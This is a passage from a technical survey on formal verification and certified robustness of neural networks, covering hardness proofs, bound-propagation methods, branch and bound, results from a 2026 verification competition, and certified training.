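The ISO/IEC 24029 standards deal specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to assess robustness with formal methods. It comes closest to requiring a proof, but it is voluntary and does not oblige organizations to carry out the assessment.

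None of the three therefore requires a formal proof of robustness. But the designers of a chatbot benchmark in the same competition write that developers should give "firm, and if possible, formal, guarantees" that a chatbot will disclose that it is not human. As long as proofs are optional, companies are likely to use them only where they cost little compared with testing.

### Why exact verification is hard

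Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proof that the answer is yes. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, since an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every other problem in the class. Most experts believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

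Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the argument and repaired them. One gap concerned membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input can be written down with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on. This makes the network linear, so linear programming, an efficient way to optimize a linear function under linear constraints, can determine whether a suitable input exists.

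Katz and colleagues showed that verification is as hard as any problem in NP by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this idea to turn a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU units, and two outputs. Each input can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

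Such a network can work as follows. Each clause gets the unit ReLU(1 − t1 − t2 − t3), where a term t is xi for "xi" and 1 − xi for "not xi". If all inputs are 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is

y1 = 1 − (sum of the clause units),

which equals 1 only if no clause unit is active. Inputs between 0 and 1 can cheat, however. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so y1 = 1 even for a contradictory formula. The second output detects this:

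y2 = sum over i of [0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − xi) − ReLU(xi − 0.5)].

The output y2 is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

To turn this into an ordinary robustness problem, we set the margin to m = 0.5 − y1 + y2, every coordinate of the original input to 0.5, and ε to 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table uses the formula "(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3)".

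| Input | y1 | y2 | m | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | The original input |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The first clause is false |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | The second clause is false |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | A solution, so the prediction changes |

If a formula has no solution, m never falls below 0.5. Rounding any input to the nearest zeros and ones gives an assignment that makes some clause false, so that clause's unit outputs 1 at the rounded point. Moving from the rounded point back to the original input, a total distance d, lowers the unit's output by at most d but raises y2 by exactly d. A certificate for the whole ball therefore proves that the formula has no solution, and a verifier that was efficient on every network would solve 3-SAT efficiently.

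Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if the weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

### Approximating the distance is also hard

Some problems that are hard to solve exactly have efficient approximate solutions. One might therefore accept a certified radius that is always at least, say, half of r*. Weng and colleagues rule this out for ℓ1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum ℓ1 distortion of every ReLU network with n neurons within a factor of

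(1 − o(1)) ln n,

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The natural logarithm is about 6.9 for 1,000 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000. The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so these values only indicate the scale.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every element of a list. Other researchers had already shown that approximating set cover within this factor is NP-hard. In a simplified version of the proof, each input is 0 or 1 and stands for leaving out or choosing one set. Each of the n elements has a hidden unit that contributes

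1 − ReLU(1 − number of chosen sets containing the element),

which is 1 if the choice covers the element and 0 if it does not. The network's output is ReLU(number of covered elements − n + 1), which is positive only if the choice covers everything.

In a small example, the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. At (0, 0, 0) no set is chosen and the output is 0. At (1, 0, 1) element 4 is missing, so the output is still 0. At (1, 1, 0) every element is covered and the output is 1. The ℓ1 distance from the origin is the number of chosen sets, so the minimum distortion, 2, is the size of the smallest cover. A good approximation of the minimum distortion is therefore also a good approximation of the smallest cover's size. The full proof adds hidden units to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

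Weng and colleagues also give a version based on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, any algorithm that achieves the ratio takes superpolynomial time, at least roughly 2^(n^c) for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Neither version covers ℓ2 or ℓ∞, the norms that most papers use.

### What the hardness results leave open

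Both are worst-case results. They show that every efficient method fails on some networks, but those may be networks nobody would train. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas are not always hard to verify in practice. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10^30 assignments each, and four verifiers solved all of them in the 2026 competition.

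The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange's proof implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. A unit that stays on or off throughout the ball is linear there, so there is no need to guess its state. In the example network, both units are unstable around the origin at every radius. Around (0.3, 0) with ε = 0.1, the inputs to both units are always between 0.1 and 0.5, so both stay on. The margin is then 1 − 2·x1 throughout the ball, so verification takes one linear calculation, which gives a minimum margin of 0.2.

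Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites networks so that stable units become unstable while the outputs stay the same, which makes the same property harder to prove. A designer can instead train a network to be easy to verify. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in theory if inputs of different classes are far enough apart. They show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them.

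The approximation theorem also does not rule out methods that do well on most networks. On MNIST networks with two or three layers of 20 units, Fast-Lin's average radius was between a third and two fifths of the exact distance, and Fast-Lin ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact computation.

### The first exact verifiers

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of about 10 to 20 units. General-purpose solvers split each ReLU into an on case and an off case, and Katz and colleagues report that the number of cases exploded in practice as well as in theory.

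Their program, Reluplex, postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and represents each ReLU by an input variable and an output variable, which may be inconsistent at first. The program repeatedly picks a variable outside its limits, or a pair that violates the ReLU rule, and corrects it. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if these repairs do not settle it. Many units never needed a split, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

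Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. For MNIST classifiers, which have 784 inputs, Weng and colleagues found Reluplex feasible only for networks with fewer than 100 units.

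Other groups wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives a, which lies between −M and M, and outputs h. The encoding, as Sälzer and Lange describe it, adds a variable s and a switch z:

a = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 − z), 0 ≤ s ≤ M·z, and z is 0 or 1.

If z = 0, s must be 0, so h = a and the unit is on; if z = 1, h must be 0 and the unit is off. In the example network at ε = 0.4, both units receive values between −0.8 and 0.8, so M = 0.8. The solver minimizes 1 − h1 − h2 over the permitted inputs and switch settings and finds a minimum of 0.2, which proves robustness at that radius. Standard solvers can handle this form, but the number of possible switch settings still doubles with every unstable unit.

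Newer verifiers have overcome the limits of these early programs for networks of this size. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Today's leading programs combine bounds that are quick to compute with branch and bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds are too loose.

### Test sets, training and run time

How quickly a certificate must be computed depends on its use. Mangal and colleagues point out that "certified defense" can refer to training a network against its worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or checking each prediction while the network is in use. The table shows what each use would require if one certificate took one second on a single machine.

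| Use | Certificates needed | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on 10,000 images | 10,000, once | 2.8 hours |
| Training on 50,000 images for 160 epochs | 8 million | 93 days |
| Checking a camera at 30 images per second | 108,000 per hour of video | 30 hours per hour of video |

Slow certification matters least in testing, which happens once per network and can be split across many machines. Even so, researchers sometimes test only a sample. Randomized smoothing needs many noisy copies of each image, so papers usually evaluate it on 500 images, 1 percent of ImageNet's validation set. With a sample that small, a certified accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

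The network changes throughout each epoch (one pass through the training images), so old bounds soon become invalid. To keep the bounding work within a day, each image could take only about 11 milliseconds, which is too short for exact verification during training. Developers can instead train with a rough, fast bound and use a slower, tighter verifier on the finished network.

At run time, delay is the main problem, because a camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. The system has to certify every input it receives, since a certificate computed earlier for a test image covers only inputs close to that image. If an attacker has changed the input by no more than ε, a certificate of radius ε around it also covers the unaltered original, so both get the same prediction. When the check fails, the system can abstain and hand the decision to a person or a backup.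 A slow or loose verifier therefore makes the system abstain on safe inputs.

### Timeouts on networks trained for certification

Recent results show that even testing can take too much computation. Konstantin Kaulen, an organizer of the 2026 competition, trained six convolutional image classifiers with recent certified training methods for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Kaulen then ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

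| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

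About 5 percent of the 60,000 checks (2,994) timed out without an answer, and these alone used almost 35 days of computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a growing bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can establish its guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

The timeouts also make it impossible to say which of the first two networks is more robust. CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but if every image that timed out is robust, its true robust accuracy is 72.62 percent and the wide network's is 74.61 percent. The wide network's lower certified accuracy may mean that it is less robust or only that it is harder to verify.

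The timeout rate is much lower at 8/255, although the ball is larger. Training for a larger budget probably leaves fewer unstable units. But ordinary accuracy is also more than 25 points lower than at 2/255, so a network that is easier to verify may be a less useful classifier.

The benchmark consists of 60 of these checks, ten for each network. Kaulen deliberately included many hard ones. Of the 60, 18 had timed out and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of six minutes per check, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, proving robustness in 27 cases and finding an adversarial example in 11. The runner-up solved 33, and no other verifier solved more than 20.

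## Computing guaranteed bounds layer by layer

Today's leading verifiers use a quick calculation to find a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If that bound is positive, no permitted change alters the prediction. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear step with a simpler region that contains every possible result. The bound is therefore valid, but it may be lower than the true minimum margin. The example network's exact ℓ∞ distance at the origin is 0.5, so we can compare each method's result with this value to see how much precision it loses.

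### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an interval for every number in the network, stored as a center c and a radius r. At the input, the center is the original image and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b changes them to

c' = Wc + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| contains the size of each weight without its sign. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval, from ReLU(c − r) to ReLU(c + r).

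In the example network, x1 + x2 has center 0 and radius 2ε, and so does x1 − x2. After the ReLUs, both intervals run from 0 to 2ε. Therefore

m ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε,

which certifies every radius below 0.25, half the true distance.

IBP loses precision here because it treats the two units as independent, although they share the same inputs. The first unit outputs 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε). No input achieves both, and their sum never exceeds 2ε. In a deep network, the same error occurs at every layer, and each layer passes overly wide intervals to the next.

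IBP takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to use as a training loss. Its bounds are usually loose on networks trained in other ways.

### Linear relaxation

Fast-Lin and CROWN, a 2018 method by several of the same researchers, keep track of how each unit depends on the input. They enclose every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

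a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any slope a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. Stable units need no approximation. Computing the bound on the margin then takes four steps.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Either way, the sum can only decrease.
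3. Express the units' inputs in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat step 2 until only the network's input x remains.
4. The margin is now at least A·x + d throughout the ball. The minimum of this linear function is A·x0 + d − ε‖A‖q, where x0 is the original input and ‖A‖q is the dual norm, as for a linear classifier.

The lines depend on l and u, so every hidden unit needs bounds too. Weng and colleagues compute them by treating each hidden unit as the output of a smaller network and applying the same procedure. They start with the first hidden layer, where the bounds are exact.

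They also subtract the rival class's score from the predicted class's score before computing bounds. Suppose the scores are 2 + h and 1 + h, where h can be anywhere from 0 to 3. Bounding each score separately allows the first to be 2 while the second is 4, even though the first is always 1 higher.

In the example network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both units, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both ReLUs have negative weights in the margin, so

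m ≥ 1 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + ε] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + ε] = 1 − 2ε − x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. Since x1 is at most ε, m is at least 1 − 3ε, so the method certifies every radius below 1/3. In ℓ2, the same calculation certifies radii up to about 0.41, and the exact distance is again 0.5.

The remaining error comes from the upper line. At (ε, ε), the first unit receives 2ε, where the line and the ReLU both give 2ε. The second receives 0, where the ReLU gives 0 but the line gives ε. This ε is the whole difference between the bound of 1 − 3ε and the true minimum of 1 − 2ε. In deeper networks, l and u also become looser from layer to layer, which raises the upper lines and adds more error.

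This example did not use the lower line, but its slope matters in most networks. Fast-Lin makes it parallel to the upper line. CROWN uses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lines. Neither rule is always best. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(z) − z/2 for z between −1 and 3 is 0. Fast-Lin's slope of 3/4 gives a lower bound of −0.25, and CROWN's slope of 1 gives −0.5, even though its lines enclose a smaller area. A slope of 1/2 gives the true minimum.

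α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound itself. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the optimization can stop at any time and still leave a correct certificate.

Fast-Lip, from the same paper as Fast-Lin, is a certified counterpart of the CLEVER score. It finds the largest possible size of each gradient entry from the bounds on each unit instead of sampling gradients. For the example network these sizes are 2 and 1, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is at most 3 and the certified radius is again 1/3. No single gradient reaches both maxima, and the true largest norm is 2.

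### From a yes-or-no check to a radius

For a given ε, these methods only show whether the lower bound is positive. To find a certified radius, Weng et al. and Boopathy et al. repeat this check while bisecting on ε. The table shows the first four steps for linear relaxation on the example network, starting from the interval [0, 1].

| ε tested | Lower bound on m | Certified? | Remaining interval |
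|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | −0.125 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.0625 | Yes | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

After ten tests, the interval is about 0.001 wide, and its lower end is a certified radius. The interval converges to 1/3 rather than to the minimum adversarial distortion of 0.5, because a loose bound can make a test fail even when there is no adversarial example within the tested radius.

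Here we could solve 1 − 3ε = 0 directly. In a deeper network, the bounds on every hidden layer change with ε, so the final bound is no longer linear in ε and bisection is easier.

### Speed and tightness in 2018

A linear programming solver can also minimize the margin over a relaxed network. This usually gives somewhat tighter bounds than substituting lines backward, but it takes much longer. Weng and colleagues found that their substitution bounds were usually within about 10 percent of the linear programming bounds, always within 35 percent, and 33 to 14,000 times as fast to compute. Beyond about 4,000 units, the linear programs became impractical to solve.

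Boopathy and colleagues adapted the method to convolutional networks. Earlier programs had converted each convolution into a fully connected layer with a huge, mostly zero weight matrix. Their program, CNN-Cert, works directly with the small filters and also handles pooling, batch normalization and residual connections. The table gives average certified ℓ∞ radii and the time per image.

| Network | Linear programming | Fast-Lin | CNN-Cert | Attack distance |
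|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.034 in 21 s | 0.031 in 0.16 s | not tested | 0.129 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8,680 units | 0.046 in 853 s | 0.041 in 9 s | 0.049 in 2.3 s | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 29,360 units | infeasible | 0.0037 in 169 s | 0.0042 in 21 s | 0.017 |

CNN-Cert was up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and up to 366 times faster than linear programming. Its advantage over Fast-Lin depends on the image size and the number of layers. Doubling the height and width of the image multiplies CNN-Cert's theoretical running time by 4 and Fast-Lin's by 64, but doubling the number of layers multiplies CNN-Cert's by 64 and Fast-Lin's by 4.

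The certified radii were still only a quarter to a third of the attack distances, and the gap was far wider on larger problems. For a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image and certified an average radius of 0.0003, while the attack distance was 0.48. Even a perturbation budget of 1/255 is 13 times that radius.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 many groups were designing better relaxations, but it was unclear how tight the bounds could get. Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of these methods has a common limit. The smallest convex region for a single unstable ReLU is a triangle bounded by the upper line, the horizontal line at 0 and the line on which output equals input. Fast-Lin, CROWN and similar methods each use a region that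 contains this triangle, so none can give a tighter bound than solving the triangle relaxation exactly.

Some researchers approached the problem through its dual, which replaces the search for the worst input with a search for the multipliers that give the best bound. One version starts from the original network without relaxing it. Salman and colleagues proved that its best possible bound is the same as the one from the relaxed network.

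Computing the limit shows whether it matters in practice. This requires two linear programs for each hidden unit, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows the share of MNIST test images that each method certified for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the networks' accuracy under a PGD attack. The fast bounds come from the same procedure as Fast-Lin's.

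| Training | ε | Fast linear bounds | Best triangle bounds | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the first two networks, the best possible relaxation certified only about ten points more than the fast method, and most of the gap to PGD remained. The exact solver often ran out of time on these networks, so its figures are also lower bounds. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the best relaxation certified a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance found by PGD.

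The third row shows the main exception, where training had already made the network easy to verify with such bounds and little gap remained. Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier therefore need not prevent progress in certified training.

The barrier also limits the example network. Only the upper lines affect its bound, and the triangle has the same upper line as Fast-Lin and CROWN. The best triangle bound is therefore also 1 − 3ε, and no choice of slopes, including α-CROWN's, can certify a radius above 1/3.

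The barrier applies only to methods that relax each nonlinear step separately, without splitting the problem. One way to avoid it is to add constraints that link several units. In the example network, let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two units. The triangles allow h1 = 2ε and h2 = ε together, but no input produces this pair, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2ε. Adding the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε raises the bound to the exact value, 1 − 2ε.

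An inequality like this, which removes impossible combinations without removing any real ones, is called a cutting plane, or cut. Checking one by hand is easy for two units, but a verifier has to find useful cuts among thousands of units. α,β-CROWN finds them with two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives cuts from parts of the problem that branch and bound has already examined.

Semidefinite programming also uses quadratic constraints to capture relations between units. It gives tight bounds but takes far more computation. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the recent method SDP-CROWN adds such constraints to linear bound propagation and still works on deep networks.

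### Branch and bound

The most widely used way past the barrier is to divide the problem into cases. An unstable ReLU is hard to bound because it could be on or off, but if the verifier handles the two cases separately, the unit is linear in each and needs no relaxation. Branch and bound splits a unit this way only when necessary. It first bounds the whole problem, and if the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable unit, creates a branch for each state and bounds each branch. The verifier has proved robustness once every branch has a positive bound.

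For the example network at ε = 0.4, linear relaxation gives m ≥ −0.2, which settles nothing. Branch and bound then proceeds as follows.

| Branch | Lower bound on m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | −0.2 | Split the first unit |
| First unit off | 0.2 | Proved |
| First unit on | −0.2 | Split the second unit |
| First unit on, second on | 0.2 | Proved |
| First unit on, second off | 0.2 | Proved |

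When the first unit is off, it contributes nothing. The verifier relaxes only the second unit, which gives m ≥ 0.6 − (x1 − x2)/2. This bound is lowest in the ball at (0.4, −0.4), where it equals 0.2. When the first unit is on, the relaxed bound is 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which still falls to −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4), so the verifier must also split on the second unit. With both units on, m = 1 − 2·x1, and with only the first on, m = 1 − x1 − x2. Both expressions are at least 0.2 in the ball.

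The three proved branches cover the whole ball, so m is at least 0.2 everywhere in it, and 0.2 is its true minimum. For a general ε, each branch gives the bound 1 − 2ε, so the same three cases certify every radius below 0.5. The network has four patterns of on and off units, but one relaxed bound covered two of them. In a large network, a single bound near the top of the search can rule out very many patterns.

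The method is complete because once a branch fixes every unit, the network is linear there and a verifier can check it exactly. At ε = 0.6, for example, the branch with both units on contains the adversarial example (0.6, 0). But in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every unstable unit, as the hardness results suggest. How many branches a verifier must check therefore depends heavily on which unit it splits first. Verifiers use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to choose the split likely to improve the bounds most.

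A verifier can also divide the set of inputs. At ε = 0.4, IBP gives m ≥ −0.6 for the whole square. If we cut the square into eight strips, each 0.1 wide in the x2 direction, IBP gives m ≥ 0.1 on every strip, so even this crude method proves that m is positive on the whole square. Splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which has five. It is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image if every input matters, since halving the range of each of the 3,072 values once would create 2^3072 boxes.

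A bound should also use each branch's condition, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. β-CROWN does this without a linear programming solver. It multiplies the left side of the condition by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the result to the quantity it is bounding. Suppose we need the minimum of −(x1 + x2) in this branch. The ball alone gives −2ε, although the true minimum is 0. Adding β(x1 + x2), which is never positive in this branch, cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0.

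α,β-CROWN improves the β values by gradient ascent together with the slopes α. The calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once.

### Skipping unnecessary work

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a program that saves time by computing bounds for fewer branches. As a verifier fixes more units, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound recalculates the bound after every split. BMiner instead fixes several units at once, in steps of increasing size, until it finds a branch it can prove. It then uses binary search to go back to the earliest provable branch, since a branch with fewer fixed units covers more of the ball. A second version predicts where that branch will be from how fast the bound is rising.

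The shortcut assumes that splitting never lowers the bound. α,β-CROWN can violate this assumption because it optimizes its slopes again in each branch, but on four of five test networks the bound never fell along at least 97 percent of the paths. On the fifth, it never fell along 72 percent of them. Over 500 problems, BMiner reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 percent.

A cascade saves time by running a fast verifier first and using slower ones only on the inputs that the first could not certify. This is safe because a valid proof from any one verifier is enough. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, semidefinite programming alone took 156 minutes and certified 22 percent of the images. With a fast linear method in front, the total time fell to 72 minutes and the certified share rose to 36 percent.

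The cascade certified a larger share of images partly because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, and the linear method certified some of the images on which it failed. A tighter method should certify everything that a looser one does, so a cascade that ends with a reliable verifier would mainly save time.

The same paper also applies the idea within the semidefinite method, adding groups of constraints one at a time and stopping as soon as the bound is good enough. It reports time savings of up to about 90 percent. Cascades help least on hard inputs, because these still go through every stage.

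### The 2026 competition

An annual competition run by Ladner and colleagues measures progress in these methods. Each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property to prove and a time limit. Programs gain 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lose 150 for a wrong answer and get none for a timeout. The best program on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. Teams choose among cloud computers of equal cost and may tune their programs to the benchmarks.

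The main track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems, and the maximum score was 2,400. The benchmarks covered image classifiers as well as networks for aircraft control, power grids, malware detection and database systems.

| Place | Program | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
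| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94 percent of the problems. It lost most of its points on a benchmark of small vision transformers, where it proved 123 of 200 properties and a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200. That benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it would not reveal errors in a verifier.

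Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 92 percent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Bak is also an organizer of the competition. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimization and exact solvers, with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its creators describe as "maybe new". It finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, two established research tools, and had the highest score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. This suggests that AI agents can now reproduce most of the engineering behind a leading verifier, at least when the methods are published and standard benchmarks can expose mistakes.

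Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows what the search contributes, because SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs. On the malware benchmark it proved 120 properties to α,β-CROWN's 121, so a simple program is enough for some networks. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image benchmarks it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties. These two results exaggerate the difference, because the benchmarks' designers had removed the images that CROWN could certify. SuperSimple also entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor.

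### Large networks and useful radii

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The first exact verifiers could handle only far smaller networks.

It does not mean that VGG-16 is robust to the usual perturbations. The 18 properties range from a change to a single pixel to a change to all 150,528 input values, and the benchmark's description does not give the radii. A one-pixel change is much easier to verify than the network's size suggests. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads in later layers, but many units remain stable. Most units also remain stable when every pixel can change, if the radius is small enough. The number of parameters is therefore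 a poor predictor of how hard a property is to prove.

The transformer benchmark supports the same point with much smaller networks. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters, about one two-thousandth as many as VGG-16, and the benchmark allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 problems. The benchmark leaves out the easy cases, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, but 1/255 is the smallest of the commonly used perturbation limits.

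In another benchmark, MetaRoom, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters classify objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. Three programs settled 99 of its 100 problems, 93 of them by proof. But the permitted movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a real robot vibrates.

The traffic sign benchmark lets every pixel change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps out of 255, a range that includes the usual budget of 8/255. No verifier proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, so most of the tested predictions were not robust, and a better verifier could not have certified them.

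## Certified defenses trained with propagated bounds

No verifier can certify an image that has an adversarial example nearby, and verifiers often run out of time on networks that weren't trained to be verified. A certified defense addresses both problems by including the guaranteed bound in the training loss, so that training also improves the bound.

The worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the ball around an image, lies between two losses that are practical to compute:

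loss at the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_ver.

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the left, while certified training minimizes the verified loss, L_ver. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and L_ver replaces m with its guaranteed lower bound over the ball. With more classes, L_ver has one such exponential term inside the logarithm for each rival class.

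Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explain why the upper bound is safer to minimize. The optimizer may settle where a lower bound is loose, because the bound understates the loss there, but it tends to move away from points where a loose upper bound overstates the loss.

In the example network at ε = 0.4, the lowest margin in the ball is 0.2, so the worst-case loss is 0.60. A PGD run that starts at (−0.1, 0.02) doesn't move and gives a loss of 0.31. IBP gives a margin of at least −0.6 and a loss of at most 1.04.

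Training can lower the IBP loss without making the network more robust. Suppose training changes the margin to 1 − 2·ReLU(x1). The ℓ∞ distance from the origin to the boundary is still 0.5, but only one unit is left, so the IBP bound is exact and the certified radius doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. But at (0.2, 0.9), the original network predicts B and the new one predicts A. If B is correct there, the new network is easier to verify but less accurate. Researchers call this over-regularization, meaning that the training loss restricts the network more than the task requires.

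### The first trainable certificates

Raghunathan and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer. Like the CLEVER score, their certificate depends on the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient in the ball. They bounded this norm by letting the slope of every hidden unit take any value from 0 to 1, whereas CLEVER samples gradients. The resulting maximization is still hard, so they relaxed it to a semidefinite program, which is convex and efficient to solve.

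For the example network, the largest gradient norm is 2 and the relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The certified radius is therefore 0.41, compared with 0.33 from linear relaxation.

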